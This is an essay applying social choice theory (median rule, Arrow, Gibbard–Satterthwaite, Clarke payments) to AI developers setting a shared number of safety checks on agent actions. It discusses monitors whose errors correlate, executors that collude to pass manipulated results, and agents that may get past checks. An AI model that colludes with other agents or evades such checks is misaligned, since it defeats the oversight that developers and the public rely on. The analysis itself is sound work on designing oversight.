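# Choosing a shared safety level among AI developers with different risk tolerances

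## The problem of setting one safety level for several developers

A shared safety level is a single setting that several AI developers must all use, such as the number of independent checks an AI system's action must pass before it takes effect. A higher level is safer and costs more. Developers may disagree about where to set it because they differ in risk tolerance, the amount of risk each accepts for a given gain. They may still differ when everyone is honest and well informed. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, addresses how a group can still settle on one number. Economists have studied how groups choose a single number since the 1940s, mainly with public spending and committee votes in mind.

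The main reason to set one safety level, rather than let each developer pick its own, is that the developers' systems share an environment. Suppose that agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from five companies trade with one another or work on the same infrastructure. An action by the least supervised agent can damage all five companies, and a company that reviews its own agents nine times gains little if another company's agents pass after one review. A jointly run service may also be able to offer only one configuration. Some agreements set only a common floor, a minimum that any participant may exceed. Cautious developers can then do more, but the group still has to agree on the minimum, as it would under the current industry proposals for common thresholds.

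*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which this problem would arise. The system governs agents that belong to different owners, through contracts written as software on a public blockchain. Some tasks, such as sorting texts by sentiment, have outputs that no simple calculation can verify. Several agents do each of these tasks separately, and the system accepts a result only if a majority agree on it. The number of agents doing the same task, k, is a redundancy level, meaning a safety level that counts duplicate and ideally independent components. Ruan and Zhang call k a constitutional parameter. The human side of the system, whose review panel needs a quorum of at least five, has authority over such parameters, and the chosen value binds every agent, whoever owns it.

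Ruan and Zhang calculate what three, five and seven copies would achieve against an executor that returns a subtly manipulated result.

| Copies (k) | Modelled chance of detection | Execution cost, relative to k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.805 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.978 | 2.33 |

These figures follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The assumptions are that each honest executor notices the manipulation with probability one half, each executor has a 12% chance of being a colluder, and a colluding majority always succeeds. With three copies, there is no colluder 68.1% of the time, which gives a detection probability of 0.875, and exactly one colluder 27.9% of the time, which gives 0.75. Colluders hold a majority in the remaining cases, so the overall detection probability is 0.805. Ruan and Zhang recommend five copies for missions worth $100,000 or more and three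 for the rest.

An owner could reasonably choose a different number of copies. Going from three copies to five raises the chance of detection by 0.129 and adds 0.67 of the basic execution cost, so it is worthwhile if the owner's expected loss from undetected manipulation is more than about five times the basic cost. Going from five to seven adds the same cost but raises the chance of detection by only 0.044, so it is worthwhile above about fifteen times. Owners who stand to lose four, ten and twenty times the basic cost would therefore choose three, five and seven copies respectively, even if they all used the same table and calculated correctly.

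### Five developers and one review service

A constructed example makes the disagreement exact. Five developers, A to E, share a review service that sends every proposed action through n checks and blocks the action if at least one check raises an objection. Each check misses a dangerous action half of the time, independently of the others. All n checks therefore miss it with probability 0.5^n, which is one in eight for three checks and one in 512 for nine. Developer i has the expected cost

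C_i(n) = s_i × 0.5^n + n

in units of the cost of one check. The stake s_i is the loss that the developer expects if nothing stops dangerous actions, whichever company's agents take them. The stakes of A to E are 3, 6, 12, 40 and 700.

Going from n checks to n + 1 changes a developer's cost by 1 − s_i × 0.5^(n+1), because the new check adds one unit and removes half of the remaining risk. The next check also adds one unit but removes only half as much risk. Each change is therefore larger than the one before it by s_i × 0.5^(n+1), which is always positive, so the cost is convex and never falls again once it has started to rise. An extra check lowers the cost as long as s_i is greater than 2^(n+1), so a developer does best with the largest n for which 2^n is below its stake. For C, with a stake of 12, that is 3, since 2^3 is 8 and 2^4 is 16. The same calculation gives 1 for A, 2 for B, 5 for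 D and 9 for E.

| Developer | Stake | Best level | Cost at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.38 | 5.09 | 9.01 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 5.19 | 9.01 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.38 | 9.02 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 21.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 6.25 | 9.08 |
| E | 700 | 9 | 351.00 | 177.00 | 90.50 | 26.88 | 10.37 |

A participant's peak is the level it likes best. Its preferences are single-peaked if every step away from the peak, in either direction, leaves it worse off. A convex cost with one lowest point guarantees this. Single-peakedness does not determine how a participant ranks two levels on opposite sides of its peak. C prefers two checks (5.00) to five (5.38), but another developer with the same peak could prefer five to two.

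Costs can violate the assumption that preferences are single-peaked. If D had to pay a set-up charge of 25 units for having any checks, its cost would be 40 with no checks, 46 with one and 31.25 with five. Of these three options, D would then prefer five checks, followed by none, then one. Fixed charges are common enough in engineering that a group should look for them before relying on theorems about single peaks.

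The peaks also don't show how strongly each developer prefers its own. Setting the level at E's peak raises A's cost to 3.6 times its minimum, while setting it at A's peak raises E's cost to about 34 times its minimum.

To get from five peaks to one level, the group needs a rule, also called a mechanism, which is a fixed procedure that turns the participants' reports into a single safety level and sometimes into payments. Averaging the reports can reward misreporting, even though it looks fair. Honest reports of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 average 4, and E's cost at four checks is 47.75. If E reports 34 instead of 9, the average rises to exactly 9 and E's cost falls to 10.37. Nobody else can tell that the report is false, because only E knows its stake. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Unlike the average, the median rule, which selects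 the middle report, is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences.

### Checks that fail together

The factor 0.5^n depends on independence, which is the least realistic part of the example. Suppose that a share b of dangerous actions slips past every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on similar language models with the same blind spot, and that the checks miss the remaining actions independently as before. The miss rate becomes

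b + (1 − b) × 0.5^n

and no number of checks brings it below b. With b at 5%, three checks miss 16.9% of dangerous actions and nine miss 5.2%; fifty would still miss 5%. For E this is expensive. Its cost at nine checks rises from 10.37 to 45.30, and 35 of those units are out of reach of any further checking.

The peaks, however, hardly move. An extra check is now worth adding if (1 − b) × s_i is greater than 2^(n+1), and at b = 5% all five developers still want the same levels as before. Even at b = 30%, only D and E want fewer checks, with D going from 5 to 4 and E from 9 to 8. The group could therefore agree on the same level as before and get far less safety from it. Halving b from 5% to 2.5% would save E about 17 units, nearly twice the cost of its nine checks, so a developer in E's position may do better to argue about the variety of the checks than about their number.

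Ruan and Zhang similarly correct their own figures. If the executors' judgements correlate at 0.3, detection with three copies falls from 0.805 to 0.708. With perfect correlation it falls to 0.480, slightly worse than one honest executor alone. They expect correlation near the top of that range when all executors run on the same language model, so they ask for a mix of models.

The size of the shared part of the error depends a good deal on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Two models' average errors on the same question correlate at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 when extreme questions count for less. On three of four data sets, pooling the models reduced their bias by a factor of at most 1.04, whereas the reduction would have been almost fourfold if their errors were independent. The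 data showed no detectable difference in error similarity between models from the same family and models from different families, so switching supplier may not make errors more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a comparable figure for forecasting, with a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three older models over 568 questions, against a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

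*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

The evidence closest to a review service is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines three frontier models as verifiers of AI agents' work. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The models also erred in different ways. GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Their errors were still not independent, since two verifiers that each erred at random on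 15% of items would share about 8% of their pooled errors. But the low overlap suggests that a varied set of strong verifiers can catch a fair amount of what any one of them misses.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of a whole system. Their software reads web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and returns the official hazard codes for a substance. They ran the reading step on three different language models and let the models vote on each code, over nine substances with ten runs each. On substances with several codes, the strongest model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. From these separate records, they estimated that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the strongest model alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle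 one alone. Voting therefore protected against the weaker models' errors but was not clearly more reliable than using the strongest model alone.

Their formula for system failure has the same form as the one with b above, except that the floor comes from the voting software. If that software fails on a share v of requests, the system fails on at least that share, however many models vote. At v = 5%, the lower estimate of the system's failure rate rises to 8.3%, which removes most of its advantage over the middle model. In the actual runs, the vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. It missed the other one when a lost connection had left only two voters.

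Nine hand-picked substances cannot settle much, and Tunctürk and colleagues do not claim otherwise. If the two weaker models failed independently, they would be expected to fail together in about three runs. They never did, but the failures were concentrated in so few substances that this could easily be luck. A majority vote is also a harsher setting than the constructed review service, where one objection blocks an action, so two weak checks can never outvote a strong one. The drawback of that arrangement is false alarms, which the example leaves out.

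### Where differences in risk tolerance come from

Two developers with the same peak may have it for different reasons, and the reason matters for what a rule can achieve.

The simplest case is a difference in stakes. E may have more customers, more property within reach of a rogue agent or heavier legal liability than A. If these are facts about E's own position, nothing A knows would change E's peak. Economists call this private values when it holds for every participant, and the classic results on truthful reporting assume it.

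Beliefs are different because they can change with new evidence. C's stake of 12 might consist of a possible loss of 1,200 and a 1% chance that it happens. If C learned from another developer's incident records that the chance was really 3%, its stake would be 36 and its peak would move from 3 to 5. Values are interdependent in this case, because what others know would change what C itself wants. C would then prefer to hear the evidence before stating any number, but a rule that collects only peaks gives it no chance to. Beliefs about the checks also matter, though less obviously. C would want two checks instead of three if it thought each missed only a quarter of dangerous actions, because two would catch nearly all of them, and it would also want two if it thought each missed 90%, because more would hardly be worth their cost.

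The remaining factor is attitude to risk. The five developers in the example minimise expected cost, which makes them risk-neutral. A risk-averse party gives up some expected wealth to avoid uncertainty; in the standard theory it has a concave utility function, under which each additional unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. Such a party does not necessarily want more prevention, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. Their result concerns self-protection, the economists' term for spending that makes a loss less likely, as the checks do. The published version of 1985, quoted by Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) in *Risk and Choice*, concludes that "contrary to intuition, self-protection is not monotonically related to risk aversion". Self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a cap on the money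 an agent can spend would, does increase with risk aversion.

A risk-averse party can refuse a safety measure that a risk-neutral party would buy. Suppose a party has a wealth of 10, faces a possible loss of 9, and can pay 0.8 to cut the probability of the loss from 0.9 to 0.8. If it is risk-neutral, it buys the reduction, because its expected wealth is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 without the purchase and 9.2 − 0.8 × 9 = 2.0 with it. Now suppose the party is risk-averse and values wealth by its square root. Without the purchase, it has 1 left if the loss happens and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.9 × √1 + 0.1 × √10 = 1.216. With the purchase, it has 0.2 or 9.2 left, and it refuses because its expected utility would fall to 0.8 × √0.2 + 0.2 × √9.2 = 0.964.

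The party pays for certain but gets only a better chance of avoiding the loss. In four cases out of five the loss still happens, and the party then has 0.2 instead of 1, the outcome a risk-averse party fears most. Gollier and colleagues say the paradox arises because money spent on prevention makes the bad state worse.

When the loss is initially improbable, the more risk-averse party buys more protection, as expected. Suppose wealth is still 10 and the loss still 9, but spending 0.9 now cuts the probability of loss from 0.1 to 0.01. The risk-neutral party now refuses, since its expected wealth would fall from 9.10 to 9.01. The square-root party buys, because its expected utility rises from 2.946 to 2.990. For quadratic utility functions, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that risk aversion raises self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below one half.

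Gollier and colleagues report a 1999 proof that the threshold depends on the utility function. They also report a 2005 result by Eeckhoudt and Gollier about prudence, which is roughly the wish to avoid additional risks when already badly off. If a risk-neutral party would choose a level of effort that leaves the probability of loss at exactly one half, every prudent party will choose less effort. Quadratic utility involves no prudence, which is why its threshold is one half.

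Most dangerous actions by AI systems presumably lead to a loss only rarely, so a more risk-averse developer will usually ask for more checks. The exception is a developer that thinks disaster is more likely than not whatever the group does. It may sincerely report a low preferred safety level because it wants to keep its money for afterwards, and the other developers could not tell from that number alone whether it expects disaster or sees no danger.

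## Majority voting and the median, 1943 to 1961

The American economist Howard Bowen used the term "social goods" for things like street lighting and national defence, which reach every citizen in the same amount, whatever each would have preferred. A safety level that binds several developers is a social good in this sense. *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (Bowen, 1943) discusses the ideal output of a social good and then the output that voting would produce, whether people vote on the whole output or on increments to the existing output.

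In the constructed example, developers A to E prefer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 checks respectively. Suppose the review service starts with one check and the developers vote on adding one check at a time. A second check passes by four votes to one, with only A against. A third passes by three to two, with A and B against. A fourth fails because only D and E want it. If the service instead starts with nine checks and the developers vote on removing one at a time, they also stop at three.

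### Black's theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black explained why such votes end at the middle peak. In *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, Black (1948) considered a committee with an odd number of members voting on motions already put forward. He assumed that the motions can be ordered so that every member's preferences are single-peaked, and proved that the median peak then wins a majority against every other motion. Such a motion was later called a Condorcet winner, an option that beats or ties every other option in a majority vote between the two, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about such votes in 1785.

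To prove this, let N be the number of participants, which is odd, and let m be the median peak. A participant whose peak is at or below m prefers m to any higher level x, because moving from m to x means moving further from that peak. Because m is the median, at least (N + 1)/2 participants have such a peak, and they form a majority. By the same argument, the participants whose peaks are at or above m form a majority for m against any lower level.

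This argument doesn't depend on how anyone compares levels on opposite sides of their own peak. The group therefore needs only the reported peaks, not full rankings or all 36 votes between pairs of levels from 1 to 9. In the constructed example, the votes between level 3 and other levels go as follows.

| Level put against 3 | For that level | For level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, B | C, D, E |
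| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | D, E | A, B, C |
| 8 or 9 | E | A, B, C, D |

D changes sides between the last two rows because level 3 costs it 8.00, which is more than the cost of seven checks (7.31) but less than the cost of eight (8.16).

The median rule is strategy-proof because a participant who misreports can only push the median away from its own peak.

In his impossibility theorem of 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet four conditions: it works for every possible set of individual rankings; it ranks x above y whenever everyone does; its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two; and it is not a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always copies one particular person's. Starr and Kravitz (2009) point out in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that any three of these conditions can be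 met by giving up the fourth. Black's theorem gives up the first, so it is consistent with Arrow's.

*Models in Political Economy* (Osborne 2025) shows that majority voting yields a consistent group ranking if an odd number of people have strict single-peaked rankings. Suppose a majority prefers x to y and a majority prefers y to z. Preferences over these three options alone are still single-peaked, so one of the three must beat the other two. Since y and z have each lost to another option, the winner must be x, so a majority also prefers x to z.

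### Even numbers and absent members

With an even number of voters, there are two middle peaks, and the majority may have no single favourite. If C leaves the constructed group, the remaining peaks are 1, 2, 5 and 9. A and B want at most two checks, while D and E want at least five. Levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 tie with one another, and each beats or ties every level outside that range. All four are Condorcet winners, so the group needs a way to break the tie.

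The group could always take the lower of the two middle peaks, or always the higher. Taking their midpoint can reward misreporting, as averaging all the reports does. With honest reports, the midpoint is 3.5. If D reports 8 instead of 5, the two middle reports become 2 and 8, and the midpoint moves to 5, D's true peak. The group could also give one member a casting vote, but the outcome would then depend on who holds it. It would be level 2 if A held the vote and level 5 if E did.

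An even number may arise because members choose not to take part. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting where attending has a cost and the outcome is a compromise, such as the median, among the attendees' favourite positions. The model has equilibria, situations in which nobody would gain by changing their own decision. Under a wide range of conditions, a bloc of moderates stays away in all of them, because their presence would move the outcome too little to be worth the cost.

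The constructed group behaves in the same way if each developer loses 0.2 units by attending. Assume that the group takes the midpoint when the number of attendees is even, and that the service averages 3.5 checks by alternating between three and four. When the other four attend, C stays at home, because attending would move the outcome from 3.5 to 3 and gain C only 0.125 units. Each of the others would lose more than one unit by leaving. The outcome is still close to the original median, but one accidental absence would now move it by 1.5 checks. The median of the remaining three would be 5 if A or B missed the meeting, and 2 if D or E did.

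Osborne and colleagues give a real example from fisheries regulation in Rhode Island. Sport fishers, who wanted conservation, and commercial fishers, who wanted larger catches, attended two successive hearings in very unequal numbers, and policy moved first towards conservation and then towards larger catches. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a group of developers should collect a report from every member it intends to bind, including those with no strong complaint.

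### Stable outcomes under other voting rules

In *Stability in voting*, Dummett and Farquharson (1961) treated voting as a game in which a majority can replace one outcome with another, and asked when there is an outcome that no majority would replace. They found that a condition weaker than Black's guarantees such an outcome. According to Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, the condition is that any three options include one that no voter ranks strictly below both of the others. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties. Black's condition permits eight of these rankings and the weaker condition ten.

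Each of the two additional rankings puts an option at one end first and treats the other two as equally bad. A developer might rank safety levels this way if its product were profitable only at the lowest level. If the group chose a higher level, the developer would withdraw the product and would not care how much higher the level was.

Dummett and Farquharson gave one voter the power to break ties. Salles gives a more general form of their theorem, which covers any voting rule under which two separate groups can never both be large enough to win, including rules that require more than a simple majority. If the five constructed developers needed four votes to change the safety level, level 1 would be unstable because B, C, D and E all prefer 2, and level 6 would be unstable because everyone except E prefers 5. No four developers would agree on a replacement for level 2, 3, 4 or 5. A group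 that started at one of those levels would therefore stay there, and the starting level would matter more than the vote.

### The median and the lowest total cost

The median can be a poor choice if the group wants to keep its combined cost low. The stakes of A to E add up to 761, so the total cost of n checks is

T(n) = 761 × 0.5^n + 5n

This is 110.1 at level 3, 48.8 at level 5, a minimum of 40.9 at level 7, and 46.5 at level 9. Most of the difference between levels 3 and 7 comes from one developer.

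| Developer | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.38 | 7.02 | +3.65 |
| B | 3.75 | 7.05 | +3.30 |
| C | 4.50 | 7.09 | +2.59 |
| D | 8.00 | 7.31 | −0.69 |
| E | 90.50 | 12.47 | −78.03 |
| Total | 110.13 | 40.95 | −69.18 |

If the group moved to level 7, A, B and C would lose about 9.5 units between them and E would gain 78, but A, B and C outvote D and E. The median would stay at 3 even if E's stake were a thousand times larger, because a vote records only which of two levels a developer prefers. E could compensate the other three several times over, but simple voting includes no payments. Even without payments, a group can use other rules that come closer than the median to the lowest total cost.

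The size of the gap depends on how far the mean stake is from the median stake. Another check reduces the total cost if the sum of the stakes, multiplied by 0.5^(n+1), is greater than 5, the check's combined cost to the five developers. Dividing by five shows that the mean stake must be greater than 2^(n+1). C applies the same test to its own stake when it votes. The mean stake is 152.2, which lies between 2^7 and 2^8, so level 7 minimizes the total cost. C's stake, the median, is 12, which lies between 2^3 and 2^4, so C prefers level 3.

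This comparison leads to the condition that economists credit to Bowen. If voters share the cost equally and their valuations of an additional unit are distributed symmetrically, as on a normal curve, the median valuation equals the mean and majority voting leads to the ideal output. The developers in the constructed example share the cost equally, since each pays one unit per check, but their stakes are far from symmetric. If the stakes were 3, 6, 12, 18 and 21, the mean and median would both be 12, and the level that won the vote, level 3, would also have the lowest total cost.

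The median level can fail to minimize total cost even when the peaks are symmetric, and the peaks are all the group can see under the median rule. For example, stakes of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 produce evenly spaced peaks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median peak is 3, but the mean stake is 18.6 and total cost is lowest at level 4. Each step up in the peak requires roughly twice the stake, so a developer with a high peak raises the mean stake much more than one with a low peak lowers it.

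*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) uses a similar comparison to explain redistribution. In its model, the size of government depends on how mean income compares with the income of the decisive voter, who is the median voter under universal suffrage and majority rule. Where a few developers have much more to lose than the rest, the median safety level will likewise tend to be too low for the group. The median level can also be too high. With stakes of 3, 6, 40, 40 and 40, the median peak is 5, but the total cost is lowest at 4.

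Minimizing the total cost is only one possible standard. Osborne also describes the leximin ordering, which compares outcomes by the position of whoever is worst off. For the constructed group, it selects level 9, where E's cost, the highest of the five, is as low as possible. Osborne thinks comparing one person's gain with another's is much harder than judging which of them is better off. The developers' costs are at least all measured in money, though the same amount may hurt a small company more than a large one. The total also leaves out everyone outside the group. If the public had a stake of 5,000 in the same dangerous actions, the lowest total would be at level 10, above even E's peak.

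### When majorities cycle

Black's theorem can fail if preferences have more than one peak. For example, three more hypothetical developers, F, G and H, must choose a low, medium or high level. F likes high best, then low, then medium, because it thinks a half-measure wastes money. G likes low best, then medium, then high. H likes medium best, then high, then low. In pairwise votes, F and G choose low over medium, G and H choose medium over high, and F and H choose high over low. Every level loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

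The order of the votes then decides the result. If the group first votes between medium and high, and then between the winner and low, it chooses low. If it starts with low against medium, it chooses high, and if it starts with high against low, it chooses medium. Medium is the median of the three peaks, but F and G both prefer low to medium.

A developer could have preferences like F's because it faces a large set-up charge, as D did earlier. A medium level could also add expense without bringing in customers, if hospitals buy only from suppliers with the highest certification. Or the developer may believe that the medium level doesn't work, perhaps because it expects capable agents to get past two checks as easily as one.

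The cycle above can arise from this last disagreement alone. Suppose the low, medium and high levels cost 1, 4 and 9 units, and everyone agrees that low misses 50% of dangerous actions and high misses 5%. F and H each have a stake of 20. F thinks medium also misses 50%, while G and H think it misses 10%.

| Developer | Stake | Believed miss rate at medium | Cost at low | Cost at medium | Cost at high |
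|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 50% | 11.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| G | 4 | 10% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| H | 20 | 10% | 11.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

It is hard to say how often real groups would run into cycles. Osborne cites a count by Gehrlein and Fishburn of all possible sets of strict rankings. With three options, at least 91% of these sets have a Condorcet winner, however many voters there are. With eight options, that minimum falls to about 58%. Such counts treat every combination of rankings as equally likely, which is implausible for safety levels. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes a 1969 simulation by Niemi, limited to three options, in which a consistent majority ranking became more likely as the share of voters with single-peaked rankings rose.

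A second condition, called single-crossing, can guarantee a majority winner even when many participants have several peaks. Preferences are single-crossing if the participants can stand in a line such that, for any two levels, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. The favourite level of the person in the middle of the line then beats any other level, because everyone on at least one side votes the same way as the middle person, and together they form a majority.

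Developers who differ only in their stakes always satisfy this condition. If k(n) is the cost of n checks and p(n) is the chance that all of them miss, developer i's cost is s_i × p(n) + k(n). The safer of two levels saves developer i s_i times the difference in p, and its checks cost every developer the same additional amount. Developers with stakes above some value therefore prefer the safer level, and those below it prefer the less safe one. This holds no matter how irregular k(n) is.

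Suppose, for instance, that each of the original five developers must pay a set-up charge of 6 units if the service has any checks at all. B's cost is now 6 with no checks, 10 with one and 9.5 with two, so its preferences are no longer single-peaked, and neither are C's. C still has the median stake and still prefers three checks, which cost it 10.5, compared with 12 for none. Three checks still beat every other level, but they beat no checks by only three votes to two.

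But a majority winner is not necessarily safe. If the set-up charge rises above 7.5, C prefers no checks and forms a majority with A and B for abolishing the service. At a charge of 25, abolishing it would cost the five developers 761 in total, while seven checks would cost them 166, including the charges.

Osborne mentions risk aversion as another characteristic by which people might be ordered. This ordering is less reliable for safety checks, because a more risk-averse party sometimes wants less prevention, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed. Disagreement about how well the checks work can also break the condition, as it does for F, G and H. Evidence would help them more than another voting rule. If a test convinced all three that medium misses 10% of dangerous actions, F would have the same preferences as H, and medium would win. If the test showed a miss rate of 50%, H would have the same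 preferences as F, and high would win.

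## The limits of truthful voting and the use of payments, 1968 to 1979

When a group averages its members' reports, limiting the range of reports does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the five constructed developers, whose honest reports average 4, may report any level from 0 to 12. If E reports 12 instead of 9, the average rises to 4.6, which the service can provide by running five checks on 60% of actions and four on the rest. E's cost then falls from 47.75 to about 35.2. The others can exaggerate in turn, and A would gain by reporting 0. Under the median rule, nobody can gain by exaggerating, but only because the developers' preferences are single-peaked. If members may have any preferences, then under every reasonable voting rule except dictatorship, a member can sometimes gain by reporting falsely.

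### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Dummett and Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in his doctoral thesis, but could not publish it in that form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. The version he published, *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975), connects the result with Arrow's theorem.

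Osborne states the theorem for a finite group choosing among at least three options, which members may rank in any strict order. A rule takes the reported rankings and selects one option. It is unanimous if it selects any option that everyone ranks first. A rule that is both unanimous and strategy-proof is a dictatorship, meaning it always selects the same member's favourite. A profitable misreport is usually called manipulation, which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* treats as a purely technical term.

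The theorem applies only when there are at least three options. With two, a majority vote is strategy-proof, and so is a rule that adopts the stricter level if at least four of five members want it. But a group cannot avoid the theorem by first narrowing nine levels to two and then voting on those, because the whole procedure still chooses among nine.

Osborne's proof uses Arrow's theorem. Under a unanimous and strategy-proof rule, if one developer raises one level in its ranking without reordering the others, the outcome must stay the same or become the raised level. Otherwise, the developer could gain by misreporting. For example, if D raised level 5 and the outcome changed from 3 to 9, both of D's rankings would still place 3 and 9 in the same order. If they place 9 higher, D would gain by reporting the new ranking when the old one is true. If they place 3 higher, D would gain by reporting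 the old ranking when the new one is true.

Suppose every developer ranks levels 3 and 9 as its top two, in either order. The outcome must then be 3 or 9. If everyone ranks 3 first, unanimity guarantees 3. Suppose the developers that prefer 9 then swap the two levels one at a time. If a swap produced some other level, the developer that made it would gain by going back to its earlier report. The order of the remaining seven levels cannot matter, because moving one of them up could only change the outcome to that level, and the outcome must be 3 or 9.

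This lets us compare any two levels by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order of the two, and seeing which one the rule selects. The comparisons cannot form a cycle. Suppose 3 beat 5, 5 beat 9 and 9 beat 3. If everyone moves these three levels to the top, the outcome is one of them, say 3. If everyone then moves 5 down to third place, the outcome must still be 3, because moving 5 back up could only keep the outcome or change it to 5. But 3 and 9 now hold the top two places, so the outcome should be 9, which is a contradiction.

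The comparisons therefore rank all the levels. This group ranking places one level above another whenever every developer does, and how it orders any two levels depends only on how the developers rank those two. Arrow's theorem implies that the group ranking always matches the same developer's ranking. The first step of the proof then shows that the original rule always selects that developer's favourite.

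The proof relies on every ranking being possible, including one that puts 3 first, 9 second and everything between them lower. Single-peaked preferences rule out that ranking, because a developer whose peak is at 3 must prefer 4 to 9.

The median rule no longer prevents members from gaining by misreporting when this restriction fails. In the earlier voting cycle among F, G and H, honest reports make medium the median, which is F's worst outcome. If F reports low instead of high, the median becomes low, which F prefers. Osborne finds it hard to see how a group could be sure that its members' preferences are single-peaked. Asking each member for one level instead of a full ranking keeps the median easy to compute, but F would still gain by misreporting.

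More elaborate ballots do not help if the procedure decides only the safety level. Suppose members could send scores or any other kind of message, and each always had a message that was best whatever the others sent. An operator could then ask members for their rankings and send the best messages for them. This would be a strategy-proof rule based on rankings, so the theorem would apply.

Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. If such a rule is strategy-proof and never selects an option when everyone prefers another, it amounts to drawing a member at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopting that member's favourite option. If each of the five constructed developers were equally likely to be drawn, the expected total cost would be 158, compared with 110 under the median rule.

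### Paying for the harm to others

A group can choose from more rules that encourage truthful reporting if the outcome includes payments as well as a safety level. Every developer would rather pay less, which rules out many conceivable preferences. Economists usually also assume that a unit of money is worth the same to a developer however much it has already paid.

In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, Tideman and Tullock (1976) trace the payment method to William Vickrey, who showed in 1961 how to pay buyers and sellers so that they would reveal their true demand and supply. Clarke and Groves, who knew neither Vickrey's work nor each other's, then found that a similar method suits public goods. Clarke published first, in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971). In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a conglomerate's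 units to send accurate information to its head. Tideman and Tullock say that Clarke's papers had made little impact, partly because his writing style was difficult and partly because almost any welfare economist would find the idea counterintuitive.

*Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle as charging each person "the cost to all others of his choice". In the constructed example, each developer reports what every safety level would cost it, and the group chooses the level with the lowest total cost. For each developer, the group then finds the level with the lowest total cost to the other four. The developer pays the difference between that total and the other four's total at the chosen level.

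With honest reports, the group chooses level 7. Without E, the other four have stakes that add up to 61, and their combined cost is

61 × 0.5^n + 4n

This is lowest at level 3, where it is 19.63. At level 7 it is 28.48, so E pays the difference of 8.85. Leaving out A, B, C or D would not change the chosen level, so they pay nothing.

E could obtain other levels by reporting a different stake, but none of them would serve it better.

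| Level that E's report produces | E's own cost | E's payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.50 | 0.00 | 90.50 |
| 5 | 26.88 | 2.28 | 29.16 |
| 6 | 16.94 | 5.33 | 22.27 |
| 7 (honest report) | 12.47 | 8.85 | 21.32 |
| 8 | 10.73 | 12.61 | 23.35 |
| 9 | 10.37 | 16.49 | 26.86 |

The general proof is short. Let c_i(n) be developer i's true cost at level n, and let R_i(n) be the sum of the costs that the others report. If the group chooses level n, developer i bears

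c_i(n) + R_i(n) − (the lowest value of R_i at any level)

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so developer i can influence only the first two. If i reports its true cost, the group chooses the level that minimises the sum of those two terms. A false report either leaves the level unchanged or moves it to one where that sum is at least as high. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report.

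Clarke's payment belongs to a wider family, Groves's payments. As Holmstrom (1979) writes them, each person receives the value that the others report for the chosen decision, plus any amount that depends only on the others' reports. In Clarke's payment, that amount is the last term above.

Clarke described the scheme as a two-part tariff. Before anyone reports, the group assigns each participant a share of the price of every unit. A participant who reports nothing counts as willing to pay exactly that share. In the example, each developer's share is one unit per check. If E reported nothing, the group would therefore choose level 3, so E's fixed charge is 3. For each check from the fourth to the seventh, E also pays a variable charge, which is the full price of five units minus what the check is worth to the others. The variable charges add up to 12.85, so E pays a total of 15.85. This equals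 its ordinary share of seven checks plus the same 8.85.

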